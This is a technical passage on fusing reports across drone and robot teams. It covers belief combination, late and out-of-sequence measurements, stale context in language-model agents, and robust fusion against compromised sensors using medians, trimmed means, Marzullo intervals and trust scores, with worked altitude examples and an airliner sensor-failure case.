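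Dempster's rule combines two reports by multiplying their masses and assigning each product to the overlap of the two sets. It discards products whose sets don't overlap, which represent conflict, and scales up the rest to total 1. Suppose the drone with the good view combines its report with one that puts 0.6 on {crane} and 0.4 on {crane, clear}. The conflict is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. After scaling, the masses are about 0.13 for {crane}, 0.78 for {clear} and 0.09 for {crane, clear}. A report from the drone in cloud would have left the first drone's masses unchanged.

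The rule assumes independent sources, so it too can count the same data twice. Combining the good-view report with a copy of itself would raise the mass on {clear} from 0.9 to 0.99.

Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when sources conflict. In his example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule rescales its product of 0.0001 to 1, making the tumour certain even though both thought it very unlikely.

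Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs cause the problem. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it a mass of zero and leaving none for ignorance, and the second ruled out meningitis in the same way. That leaves a tumour as the only possible diagnosis, and Bayes' rule would give the same answer from the same numbers. If each doctor instead reserves 10% of the mass for "any of the three", the combined mass on a tumour falls to about 1%, with meningitis and concussion at 47% each.

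The reply explains the example, but the allowance for error has to be based on evidence about the sources. Scaling also hides the conflict, which was 0.9999 in Zadeh's example, so the drones should keep the conflict figure and check the reports when it is high.

### Decentralized Belief Consensus

Zager and colleagues designed the Decentralized Belief Consensus (DBC) algorithm to give uncertain reports less influence. Each robot assigns a probability to each possible class of an object and calculates their Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The robot converts this entropy to a certainty, Ω = 1/(1 + H), and averages its own probabilities with its neighbours', weighting each set by its certainty.

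For example, suppose a ground robot gives a 95% probability that an object is a mine and a drone gives 75%. Weighting the reports by their certainties, 0.78 and 0.55, gives an average of 87%. If the two observations were independent and the prior probability of a mine was 50%, Bayes' rule would give 98%. An average cannot exceed its highest input, so repeating a report can't push the probability above that level, but independent confirmation can't either.

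The algorithm doesn't fully separate ignorance from doubt. With two classes, a 50–50 belief has the maximum entropy of 1 but still a certainty of 0.5. Such a belief from a robot that could not see the object would lower the ground robot's 95% to 77%. Robots could avoid this by sending nothing about places they could not observe.

Zager and colleagues tested DBC in a simulation in which one drone and two ground robots searched a 1,600 by 1,000 m area for 28 mines, with message delays of 50 to 100 ms. They ran each configuration ten times and added false detections, up to 50% of the number of real objects. They measured error by adding up the gaps between the robots' beliefs and the truth.

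| Method | Error without false detections | Error with 50% false detections |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Expectation-based Extreme Value, which commits fully once opinion clearly favours one side | 0.0 | 84 |
| Collective Decision through Cross-Inhibition, modelled on honeybees choosing a nest | 5.1 | 79.3 |

DBC took 63.6 seconds to reach agreement without false detections and 107.9 seconds at the highest level of false detections, while the extreme-value method took about 30 seconds throughout. Both methods reached agreement on every object at every level, so the agreement rate did not reveal that one of them was often wrong.

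With 12 robots and 33% false detections, DBC's total error was 15.8, compared with 96.0 for the extreme-value method and 133.5 for plain averaging. Larger teams have larger totals partly because the total sums every robot's error, but DBC's error per robot also rose, from roughly 0.8 with three robots to 1.3 with twelve.

The low error depends on how the simulation produced false detections. Their probabilities tended to be less concentrated, so DBC gave them less weight. Zager and colleagues acknowledge that entropy measures how concentrated a belief is, not whether it is correct. If several robots shared the same miscalibrated camera software, they could all report a false mine with high confidence, and DBC would give those reports the most weight. The tests also did not vary the rate of lost messages or use physical robots.

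## Using information that arrives late

Fusion works best when every reading describes the same moment. Over a poor radio link, a message may describe the helicopter as it was half a second ago, and it may arrive after a newer one.

### Observation time and clock error

Each report should include the time of observation, because that is when the reported altitude was true. Suppose drone 3 measures the helicopter's altitude as 124 m at 12:00:00.0 and drone 5 measures it as 118 m at 12:00:00.3. If interference delays drone 3's message by half a second, drone 1 receives the 124 m reading last. Sorting the readings by arrival time would make the helicopter appear to be climbing, when their observation times suggest it is descending.

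Aviation rules for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, also count delay from the observation. The European rules in EASA's *CS ACNS.D.ADSB.110 Horizontal position and velocity data refresh rate* allow a total delay of 1.5 s from the data's "time of applicability". The American rules in the online federal regulations (eCFR) allow 2.0 s between measurement and transmission, and require the aircraft to correct for any delay above 0.6 s by extrapolating its position to the time of transmission. At 100 m/s, an aircraft covers 60 m in the 0.6 s that may remain uncorrected.

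Clock errors also affect how old a report appears. If the sender's clock is 50 ms fast and the receiver's is 50 ms slow, a report made 100 ms ago looks brand new. The real age can exceed the apparent age by the sum of the two clock errors.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, built this allowance into a collision check for quadcopters. Each aircraft repeatedly calculates its reachable set, a region containing every position it could occupy during the next T seconds, and broadcasts it with a start time. A receiver whose own clock reads t uses the set only if

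t < t_start + T − δᵢ − δⱼ

where δᵢ and δⱼ are the largest possible errors of the receiver's and sender's clocks. With T = 1 s and errors of 50 ms each, the set expires after 0.9 s. The check is only as good as those error limits, which have to come from a clock synchronization protocol.

Clock error also affects joint actions. Two drones that agree to pass at 12:00:10 could start 100 ms apart, which at 20 m/s puts one of them 2 m out of place.

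### Discarding, replaying or correcting

A designer has to choose how a system handles a late report. Suppose a drone's estimate of a helicopter's altitude has a variance of 4 m², and the helicopter's unpredictable movement adds 2 m² in each interval between readings. The next two readings each have a variance of 4 m², but the second arrives first. By the time the first arrives, the drone has already moved its estimate forward two intervals and used the second reading.

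| Treatment of the late reading | Variance the drone calculates | Real variance |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 2.67 m² | 2.67 m² |
| Use it as if it were new | 1.60 m² | 2.24 m² |
| Roll back and replay | 2.10 m² | 2.10 m² |
| Exact out-of-sequence update | 2.10 m² | 2.10 m² |

If the drone treats the old reading as new, its estimate is more accurate than if it discarded the reading, but it overestimates that accuracy, so the estimate is no longer conservative.

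Discarding a late reading takes no extra memory or calculation. MathWorks' *Introduction to Out-of-Sequence Measurement Handling*, the documentation for a commercial tracking toolbox, recommends it for most systems that update frequently, where losing one reading does little harm. In *Forward Prediction-based Approach to Target-Tracking with Out-of-Sequence Measurements*, Rhéaume and Benaskeur (2008) calculated the effect on tracking an object's position and speed. Discarding a reading from the latest interval raised the total variance by 30.5% compared with using it properly. The increase was 16.0% for a reading from one interval earlier and 7.8% for one from two intervals earlier, so there is less to gain from using older reports.

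To roll back and replay, the drone restores the estimate it held just before the late reading's timestamp, applies that reading, and then reapplies every later reading in order. This gives the same result as if nothing had been late. The drone must keep a buffer of past readings and estimates, and repeat all the calculations since the timestamp. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes a complication for vehicles that update their estimates with every reading from their motion sensors. A late report's timestamp usually falls between two of these readings, so the vehicle must interpolate between them to create an estimate for that moment.

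An out-of-sequence update avoids the replay. The filter predicts backwards from the current estimate to the time of the late reading, compares the prediction with the reading, and corrects the current estimate directly. As Bar-Shalom (2000) explains in *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking*, predicting backwards is harder than predicting forwards because the helicopter's present altitude depends on the gusts of the past second but not on those of the next. Earlier methods ignored this dependence or allowed for only part of it, and Bar-Shalom derived the exact correction.

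In Rhéaume and Benaskeur's tests, the exact correction matched replay when the late reading came from the latest interval. One simplified version calculated a total variance 4.8% below replay's when the object moved most erratically. Replay makes the best possible use of the data, so this lower variance understates the real uncertainty.

The memory needed depends on how late a report may be. To track position and speed along two axes, a filter that never handles late reports stores 15 numbers. An extended version of Bar-Shalom's method stores 30 if it accepts reports from the latest interval only, and 75 if it accepts them from the last four. Rhéaume and Benaskeur proposed keeping one old estimate, predicting the late reading forward from it, and subtracting the history that this prediction shares with the current estimate, much as a channel filter does. Their method stores 30 numbers however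 late the report is, and in their tests was as accurate as the extended method. Both methods are approximate for readings older than one interval.

With seven drones and one altitude, memory is rarely the deciding factor, so the drones can replay their stored reports when a late one arrives. They still need an age limit for late reports, because any buffer is finite. MathWorks' trackers, for example, ignore reports older than their stored history.

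### Widening old bounds

The drones' rule for passing uses hard limits on altitude, and these need to widen with age:

half-width = measurement error + maximum rate of change × age

If the helicopter can climb or sink at up to 10 m/s, a report that was accurate to within ±4 m is accurate only to within ±8 m after 0.4 s. The table applies this calculation to the five honest reports.

| Report | Lower limit when new | Lower limit after 0.4 s | Time for which it permits passing by itself |
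|---|---|---|---|
| 118 m | 114 m | 110 m | Never |
| 120 m | 116 m | 112 m | 0.1 s |
| 121 m | 117 m | 113 m | 0.2 s |
| 122 m | 118 m | 114 m | 0.3 s |
| 124 m | 120 m | 116 m | 0.5 s |

Clock error counts as extra age. If each clock may be wrong by 50 ms, every time in the last column shrinks by 0.1 s, and the 120 m report is usable only at the instant of measurement.

Before combining reports, a drone has to bring them to the same moment by widening each one's range according to its age. A new report of 118 m gives a range of 114 to 122 m, and a report of 124 m that is 0.4 s old gives 116 to 132 m. The ranges overlap from 116 to 122 m. Without the widening, the overlap would be 120 to 122 m, and the drone would assume 4 m of clearance that the evidence does not support.

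The reading's age runs until the drone relies on the altitude, which happens after it decides. If the formation will be under the helicopter one second after the observation, the limits are ±14 m, so the reading would have to be at least 129 m. If the helicopter's crew had committed to keeping their vertical speed below 1 m/s, a reading of 120 m would be enough. The safety case would then depend on that commitment, because a helicopter that breaks it can leave the calculated range without any drone having made an error.

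A sender can often put tighter bounds on its own future states than its neighbours could. In Tran and colleagues' system, a quadcopter calculates its reachable set from the control command it is executing. A neighbour without access to that command would have to allow for every manoeuvre the quadcopter can perform.

### What silence could mean

When a drone stops receiving reports from a neighbour, the neighbour may have nothing new to report, its radio may have failed, or someone may be jamming the link. If drones transmit only when something changes, the receiving drone can't tell these cases apart.

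A heartbeat is a short message that an agent sends at fixed intervals even when it has no news. A sequence number marks a message's place in the order the agent sent them. For example, each drone might send a numbered heartbeat every 100 ms.

| What drone 1 receives from drone 4 | What drone 1 can conclude |
|---|---|
| 41, 42, 43, each with "no change" | Drone 4 is running and the link works |
| 41, 42, 45 | Messages 43 and 44 are lost or late |
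| 41, 42, then nothing | Drone 4, its radio or the link has failed, or there is jamming |

Drone 1 can narrow down the last case by comparing radio links. If drone 2 still receives drone 4's messages, the fault lies between drones 1 and 4. If drone 1 loses contact with all six neighbours at once, its own receiver or a jammer is the more likely cause. Neither comparison is conclusive, and drone 1 cannot make the first if it has also lost contact with drone 2.

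Regular reporting also helps with replay. Rhéaume and Benaskeur point out that when readings come at a fixed rate, a tracker can detect a missing one and save the estimate from just before the gap in case the reading arrives later.

A heartbeat should contain the time of the latest observation as well as the time of sending. Otherwise a drone whose camera has been in cloud for ten seconds can keep sending "no change", and its neighbours will treat ten-second-old information as fresh. Signatures and sequence numbers together let a receiver reject a heartbeat that an attacker has recorded and sent again, because the receiver has already seen its number. They don't protect against a compromised drone that sends false reports on time and with correct sequence numbers.

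The drones can respond to silence without knowing its cause or declaring the sender faulty. Drone 1 can keep widening the limits on drone 4's last report, and once they reach 115 m, the report no longer permits a pass.

### Acting before every neighbour has reported

If agents wait for their slowest neighbour, every decision can be out of date. *Asynchronous Distributed Bandit Submodular Maximization under Heterogeneous Communication Delays* (Sharma, Xu and Tzoumas, 2026) lets agents act on what they have heard from neighbours so far and correct themselves later. The agents are cameras that choose where to point so that together they see as many moving targets as possible. The value of a camera's choice depends on its neighbours' choices, because a second camera watching the same target adds little.

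In each round, a camera picks a heading at random, favouring headings that have worked well, and broadcasts its choice. It immediately estimates the value of that choice, using the last known heading of any neighbour it has not yet heard from, and adjusts its preferences. When a missing message arrives, the camera recalculates the value for that earlier round and adds or subtracts the difference.

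Sharma and colleagues simulated 16 cameras and 80 targets, with delays that varied between links and rounds. They compared their method with one that waits for all the neighbours' messages before each adjustment. With delays of up to one round, the two performed equally well. With delays of up to 20 or 30 rounds, their method kept three to five more targets in view, an advantage of roughly 20%, even though its cameras acted at slightly different times and the other method's cameras were synchronized. However, Sharma and colleagues scaled up the learning rate for both methods, which they say favours their own.

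In a second, preliminary simulation, the cameras gathered information about 72 targets. The advantage reached 14.81% at the longest delays, and performance fell roughly in proportion to the mismatch between clocks.

The method assumes that delays and clock mismatches have upper limits, and its guarantees concern average performance. The formation could therefore use it to point its cameras at the helicopter, but not to decide whether to fly under it. A camera that guesses wrongly about its neighbour only misses a few targets until the correction arrives, whereas a drone that wrongly guesses that its neighbour is still passing may hit it before the correction arrives.

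### Stale context in software agents

Agents built on language models work from a context, the text the model receives each time it runs. This text includes the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of files the agent has read. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) call an observation stale if it is still in the context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the same source again.

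In one example, an agent reads in a file that a shop gives free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify.

Widening a bound would not help here, because a file has no maximum rate of change. The threshold can go from 100 to 50, or to 5,000, in one edit. The system has to detect the change itself, and Liu and colleagues' framework, Concord, does so in three steps:

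1. Registration: when a result enters the context, Concord records which source it came from, which version, and which lines.
2. Invalidation: when a source changes, Concord finds the observations that depend on it, including those of other agents, and marks them stale if the edit overlaps the lines they cover.
3. Reconciliation: Concord refreshes the stale text, attaches a warning, removes the text from future prompts, or makes the agent read the source again.

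Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions that require facts from several documents. They altered a fact in a document, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original. They counted the agent as having recovered if its final answer matched the restored document. With unaltered documents, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly, so the errors below come from the change.

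| Model | No help | Alert that a file changed | Agent must view the changes before answering | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alerts often failed because the agents did not act on them. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it did not. Making agents view the changes worked better but used many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and Concord used 46.4% fewer.

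The perfect scores come from a narrow test. Liu and colleagues set up every race between reading and editing themselves, and they tested only local files. The prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool. Concord also doesn't revise summaries or plans that an agent has already based on stale text, so in the drone example, correcting the helicopter's altitude would leave the flight plan unchanged.

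Information can also go out of date after an agent reads it but before the agent writes something based on it. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of four agents working on one software project. Two read a database description that specifies PostgreSQL. A third then switches the project to SQLite. The first two finish and save their work for PostgreSQL, and no error appears.

S-Bus is a server that sits between agents and their shared data. It logs which version of each item an agent has fetched. When the agent tries to save its work, S-Bus rejects the save if any of those items has changed since, and the agent must read the new version and redo the work. In a test on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 saves came from agents with out-of-date data when the check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on.

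The log records only what agents fetch through the server. Within a single step, it covered 26.1% of the items they referred to. Keeping the log for a whole session raised that share, but Khan puts it below 70% after allowing for items that agents claimed to have used but had not.

S-Bus works best when each agent writes its own item and only reads the others. When all the agents wrote one shared item, every result contained contradictions with the check on, compared with 85.6% of results with it off, because S-Bus preserved every agent's contribution even where they conflicted. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that such difficulties arise because shared memory for language-model agents has no equivalent of processor designers' precise rules for when one processor's write becomes visible to the others and in what order.

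## Limiting the effect of false reports

Fusion and corrections for delay both give bad results when some reports are lies. Suppose the two compromised drones report 300 m while the honest drones report 118, 120, 121, 122 and 124 m. The mean of the seven reports is about 172 m, although the helicopter is at 121 m. A drone that receives these reports can't tell which two are false, but several methods keep its estimate close to the honest readings if no more than f reports are false.

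An attacker can cause a false report without hijacking a computer. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, describe how an attacker can store a radar's pulse and play it back late, so that the radar reports whatever distance the attacker chooses. Each microsecond of extra delay adds about 150 m to the reported distance.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

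A single false report can move a mean to any value. If one of seven reports is falsified by 70 m, the mean shifts by 10 m.

Weighting reports by their stated accuracy makes the attack easier. If one false report gives 300 m with a claimed variance of 0.01 m², and five honest readings each have a variance of 4 m², the false report gets about 99% of the weight and pulls the estimate to 298 m. Covariance intersection, set to minimize the variance, would use the false value alone. Receivers should therefore use accuracy figures that the designer fixed before take-off, rather than those sent with the report.

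The median is the middle of the seven reports when sorted, which is 122 m. A trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest reports and averages the rest. Here it drops 118 m, 120 m and both reports of 300 m, then averages 121, 122 and 124 m to give about 122.3 m.

Trimming limits the effect of a false report even when that report survives. The drone has dropped two reports at least as high as the survivor. Since the survivor is one of the two false reports, only one of the dropped pair can be false, so at least one honest report is as high or higher. The same argument applies at the low end. All the surviving reports, and therefore their average, are within the range of the honest reports.

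The trimmed mean, like any value in that range, is within 4 m of the truth, so its lower limit is 118.3 m, which permits passing. The drone can't assume the smaller uncertainty that comes from averaging honest readings, because the liars influenced which reports were kept.

These methods lose some precision when no reports are deceptive. If all seven drones sent honest reports with normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 m², the mean would have a variance of 0.57 m² and the median about 0.84 m².

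The trimmed mean also depends on choosing f correctly. If the drone that measured 124 m were also compromised and reported 300 m, trimming two reports from each end would leave 121, 122 and 300 m. Their mean is 181 m, while the median would still be 122 m.

### Marzullo's interval method

Keith Marzullo published a method in 1990 that fuses intervals instead of single values. Each working sensor supplies an interval that contains the true value, and the method finds where at least n − f of the intervals overlap. For the drones, it works as follows:

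1. Turn each report into an interval, so that 118 m becomes 114 to 122 m.
2. Put all 14 endpoints in ascending order.
3. Go up the list with a counter, adding one at each lower end and subtracting one after each upper end.
4. Note the lowest and highest altitudes at which the counter is at least n − f = 5. The fused interval runs from one to the other.

All five intervals from the honest reports contain the true altitude, so the counter reaches at least five there. The fused interval therefore contains the true altitude, whatever values the false reports give.

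| Both liars report | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Marzullo's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 172.1 m | 122 m | 122.3 m | 120 to 122 m |
| 124 m | 121.9 m | 122 m | 122.3 m | 120 to 125 m |
| 121 m | 121.0 m | 121 m | 121.0 m | 117 to 125 m |

Reports of 300 m don't affect the result, because their intervals overlap no honest interval. The liars can widen the result most by both reporting 121 m, the true altitude. Their intervals raise the count to five at altitudes that only three honest intervals cover. They can't stretch the result beyond 117 to 125 m, because two liars always need three honest intervals to reach a count of five. The lower end is still above 115 m, so passing remains allowed.

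If the reports are 0.4 s old, each interval widens to ±8 m. In the worst case, the lower end of the fused interval is then 113 m, and the drones must wait for newer reports. Without the false reports it would be 116 m, so the liars can prevent a safe pass. However, they cannot get a pass approved when the helicopter is too low, because if the helicopter were at 114 m, the fused interval would have to include 114 m.

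If the drone leaves out an honest report because it is late, there may be only four intervals that contain the true altitude, and the region where five overlap could exclude it. The drone should instead treat a missing report as an interval that covers every altitude. If the 124 m report were missing, the worst lower end with new readings would be 116 m. If the 122 m report were missing too, that lower end would be 114 m, and the formation could not pass.

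Marzullo also gave limits on the width of the result. At least n − f intervals contain its lower end, and at least n − f contain its upper end. These two groups share at least n − 2f intervals, each of which must be at least as wide as the result.

- If f is below n/3, then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one shared interval is honest. The result is no wider than that honest interval. For the drones, the limit is 8 m, which the liars reach by reporting 121 m.
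- If f is at least n/3 but below n/2, there is still at least one shared interval, but it may belong to a liar. Suppose only five drones report, and two of them are liars claiming 121 m ± 50 m. If the honest readings are 118, 121 and 124 m, the result is 114 to 128 m, wider than any honest interval.
- If f is n/2 or more, the width has no limit.

### Why the honest sources need a majority

Suppose four drones report 300 m and three report about 121 m. The helicopter may be at 121 m and the first four drones lying, or at 300 m and the other three lying. The messages are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the reports alone can tell which is true. When every source measures the same thing, the number of sources, n, must therefore be more than twice the number that may be lying, f.

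A designer also needs a justified limit on f. Fang and colleagues point out that medians, trimmed means and similar methods are not guaranteed to be accurate when the number of attacked sensors is unknown. To tolerate a dishonest majority, the receiver needs outside information, such as each source's past reliability.

### Partial views

An honest majority may not be enough when agents measure different things. Doostmohammadian and colleagues call a system observable if its complete state can be worked out from its outputs over time. Suppose the state is the helicopter's altitude and vertical speed. A drone that measures altitude can recover both, because two readings a known time apart also give the speed, but one that measures only vertical speed can never recover the altitude.

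Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi showed that, for a linear system with noiseless sensors, a receiver can recover the state despite f attacked sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2f sensors are removed. Later work calls this redundancy condition 2f-sparse observability.

The condition is necessary because an attacker could otherwise make two states equally plausible. Suppose two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2f of the sensors. The attacker can make f of those 2f sensors match the first state and the other f match the second. Either state would then explain all the readings if f sensors were false, so the receiver cannot tell which state is correct.

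For example, suppose four of the seven drones measure altitude and the other three measure only vertical speed. If two altitude drones are compromised, they can report 300 m while the two honest ones report 121 m, and all seven can agree on the vertical speed. The altitude is then undetermined, even though five drones are honest. With four altitude drones, the formation can tolerate only one compromised altitude drone. It needs five to tolerate two.

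The calculation can be hard even when the condition is met. Fang and colleagues note that the best-performing methods of this kind generally search every subset of sensors that an attacker might control. If two of seven drones send false reports, there are 21 subsets to search, but if ten of 50 sensors do, there are about 10 billion. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, whereas Fang and colleagues allow the attacked sensors to change at every time step.

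Attacks can also reduce observability by removing readings. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) studies two small quadrotors that locate themselves by looking at a ground vehicle of known size. Slight changes to the camera image can alter the box the vision software draws around the vehicle. If the box becomes a fifth narrower, the vehicle appears a quarter further away. Other changes make the software misidentify the vehicle, so the position reading disappears. The quadrotor's motion sensors can't replace that reading, because they don't measure its starting position or heading on the shared map.

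### Estimating several coordinates

If each report is a position, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a location where the object cannot be. Suppose the drones are tracking a truck on a straight diagonal road, where the east and north coordinates always add up to 1,000 m.

| Source | East | North | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest drone 1 | 480 m | 520 m | 1,000 m |
| Honest drone 2 | 490 m | 510 m | 1,000 m |
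| Honest drone 3 | 500 m | 500 m | 1,000 m |
| Honest drone 4 | 510 m | 490 m | 1,000 m |
| Honest drone 5 | 520 m | 480 m | 1,000 m |
| Each of two liars | 900 m | 900 m | 1,800 m |
| Median of each column | 510 m | 510 m | 1,020 m |

Each median is within the honest range for its own coordinate, but together they put the truck about 14 m off the road.

A stricter method looks for a point that lies inside the area spanned by every group of n − f reports. One of those groups comes entirely from honest drones, so the point must lie among the honest positions, which in this example means on the road. Such a point always exists if there are at least (d + 1)f + 1 reports, where d is the number of coordinates. With two liars, seven drones are enough for a position on a map, but a position that includes altitude needs nine.

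### Plausible lies

If both false reports are 124 m, the trimmed mean is 122.3 m, the same as when they are both 300 m. The smaller error is much harder to detect, because a working altimeter could easily be off by 3 m. It can also do lasting damage, because random errors tend to cancel over many readings, while consistently false reports keep shifting the estimate in the same direction. In this example, trimming limits that shift to about 1.3 m.

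The same problem affects systems that learn what normal data look like. Fang and colleagues explain that such a system accepts any sequence of readings that a real object could have produced. An attacker can therefore replace the object's actual path with another realistic one, and the error can be as large as the distance between the two. Fang and colleagues add a check that compares each reading with a prediction based on previously accepted readings.

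### Two frozen sensors out of three

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea off the French coast, killing all seven people on board. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving in level flight and never moved again, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

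The cause, according to David and Sartorius (2011) in *Hands across the sea*, was water that froze inside two of the sensors during the cruise. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors. The two sensors stuck at readings of 4.2° and 3.8°, according to extracts from the official report in Albright (2016). The aircraft's monitoring system did not warn the crew, because the two sensors had stopped at almost the same time and angle.

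The crew then slowed down to test the stall protection at about 3,000 feet, instead of the 14,000 feet specified in Airbus's manual. The protection did not activate because the two frozen sensors still indicated a normal cruise angle. A stall warning sounded, so the investigators concluded that the third sensor was working. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the stabilizer fully nose-up, and he lost control. The flight recordings ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

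Comparing each sensor with the average of all three makes this kind of failure worse. If two frozen sensors read a and the working one reads b, the average is (2a + b)/3. The working sensor differs from it by twice as much as each frozen one does, so it is the first to exceed any threshold. This happened in the A321 incident that the BFU investigated. A median or Marzullo's method would also have followed the frozen pair, because three sensors can tolerate only one fault.

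A different kind of measurement did reveal a problem on flight 888T. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. According to the extracts in Albright, the two figures disagreed and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. An airworthiness directive from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires some aircraft in the A320 family to have flight control computers that are better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

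### Different lies to different drones

The methods above protect each drone's own estimate, but they don't make the estimates match. Suppose the liars report 300 m to drone 1 and 0 m to drone 2. Drone 1 calculates a trimmed mean of 122.3 m. Drone 2 drops both zeros along with 122 and 124 m, then averages the remaining 118, 120 and 121 m to get about 119.7 m. Both results are within the range of the honest reports, but they are 2.7 m apart. The drones can narrow that gap by repeatedly exchanging estimates and trimming them.

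With intervals, a similar attack can change which action a drone classifies as safe. Suppose the reports are 0.4 s old, and the liars send 300 m to drone 1 and 121 m to drone 2. Drone 1 calculates a lower limit of 116 m, which permits passing, while drone 2 calculates 113 m, which does not. Drone 1 could then pass while drone 2 stops, even though both followed the method correctly.

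## Working out which sources to trust

Trimming and interval methods treat all seven reports alike, even if one drone has been wrong throughout the flight. Trust estimation uses each sender's record to identify deceptive senders or give their reports less weight.

Finding the liars can let the formation pass. When the reports are 0.4 s old and both liars claim 121 m, Marzullo's method gives a lower limit of 113 m, so the formation has to hover. If the drones correctly exclude one liar, six reports remain with at most one false, and the limit rises to 114 m. If they correctly exclude both, the limit rises to 116 m and they can pass.

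Excluding an honest drone by mistake is dangerous. Suppose the helicopter is at 114 m, and the drones exclude an honest member and assume that only one liar remains. In the worst case, the four remaining honest drones all read 118 m and the two liars claim 121 m. The method now requires five of the six intervals to overlap, which gives a lower limit of 117 m and permits a pass. If the drones had kept f at 2, the method would have required only four, and the limit would have been 114 m. The drones should therefore lower f only when they have proof that a drone is faulty, and use suspicion only to choose among results that the fixed bounds already allow.

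### Trust as a probability distribution

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, describe a scheme for drones that watch the ground and share the objects they track. Each drone estimates how far it can trust every neighbour and every tracked object, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scheme is a hidden Markov model, meaning that trust is a changing quantity that no sensor can measure, so the drone has to infer it from other data. At each step, the drone:

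1. carries its previous trust estimates forward to the present
2. works out which objects a neighbour should have seen, given its position and camera, and compares them with the neighbour's report
3. converts each match or mismatch into a "pseudomeasurement" of trust, with a value v and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and updates its estimates.

A Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β, represents each estimate. Roughly, α counts the evidence for trusting the neighbour and β the evidence against, and the mean is α/(α + β). The update is:

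new α = α + cv

new β = β + c(1 − v)

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), a companion paper on road vehicles, gives exact rules for v and c. If the neighbour reports an object, v is the current trust in that object. If the neighbour misses an object within its field of view, v is 1 minus the trust in that object. Objects outside its field of view do not count. The confidence c is 1 minus the variance of the trust in the object. Trust in an object depends in turn on trust in the agents that report it, so the algorithm updates the two alternately.

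Suppose drone 1's trust in drone 4 is Beta(8, 2), so its mean is 0.8. Drone 4 then fails to report a crane that should be in plain view, and drone 1's trust in the crane is 0.9 with a variance close to zero. This gives v = 0.1 and c ≈ 1, so the new distribution is Beta(8.1, 2.9) and the mean falls to 0.74.

Hallyburton and Pajic want trust to build slowly and fall quickly, so they multiply the amount added to β when v is low. With a multiplier of 5, the result is Beta(8.1, 6.5), with a mean of 0.55. Drone 4 would then need 36 correct reports of equally well-established objects to return to 0.8. At ten updates a second, that takes only 3.6 s.

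### Using trust as a weight

The drone then fuses its neighbours' estimates by covariance intersection, weighting each neighbour in proportion to its mean trust. This reduces the effect of a lie but sets no upper bound on it. If the five honest drones each have a trust of 0.9 and the two liars, both reporting 300 m, have 0.1, the estimate is 128.6 m. This is much closer to the true altitude of 121 m than the unweighted 172 m, but still 7.6 m too high. The calculated variance remains 4 m², so the stated range of 124.6 to 132.6 m excludes the true altitude.

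Trimming the reports before weighting them by trust keeps any weighted average of the remaining reports within the range of the honest ones. A mistaken trust score can then make the estimate less accurate, but it can't move the estimate outside that range.

### Results from simulated drones and vehicles

Hallyburton and Pajic tested the aerial scheme with up to 50 drones over a simulated city. In the main case, which used 25 drones, an attacker began adding false objects to some drones' reports after 1.5 s. Precision, the share of reported objects that were real, fell at first with or without the scheme, but then recovered to about its earlier level when the scheme was used. The trust estimates reached an accuracy of about 80%, which measures not the share of attackers caught but how close the estimates came to complete trust in everything genuine and none in anything false.

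Accuracy rose as more drones watched the same areas and fell as the attacker compromised more drones. If only one drone could see an area, no other drone's report could expose a false object there. The tests left out late and lost messages, on the grounds that buffering can handle them. Buffering recovers a lost message but delivers it late, and a drone that compared an old report with a new one might wrongly reduce its trust in an honest neighbour.

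In the road version, MATE, vehicles and roadside sensors send their data to a trusted central computer. Hallyburton and Pajic calculate each field of view from laser-scanner data, because parked cars and buildings block much of the view at street level. They tested three attacks on groups of four agents:

- When one agent reported stationary false objects, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had caused.
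- When two agents reported false objects that wandered at random, it reduced the error by 76% on average.
- When one agent hid two real objects, the shared picture hardly changed because other agents could see them, but MATE still detected the dishonest agent.

The second result may seem surprising because half of the agents were dishonest. It probably occurred because the false objects moved at random, so the false reports rarely matched. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that several attackers reporting the same false object would be harder to catch, unless highly trusted agents contradicted them.

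### Checking shared data against a vehicle's own view

Vehicles often share feature maps, large grids of numbers that a neural network calculates from sensor data. An attacker can make small changes to these numbers that cause the combined system to miss real cars or detect ones that aren't there.

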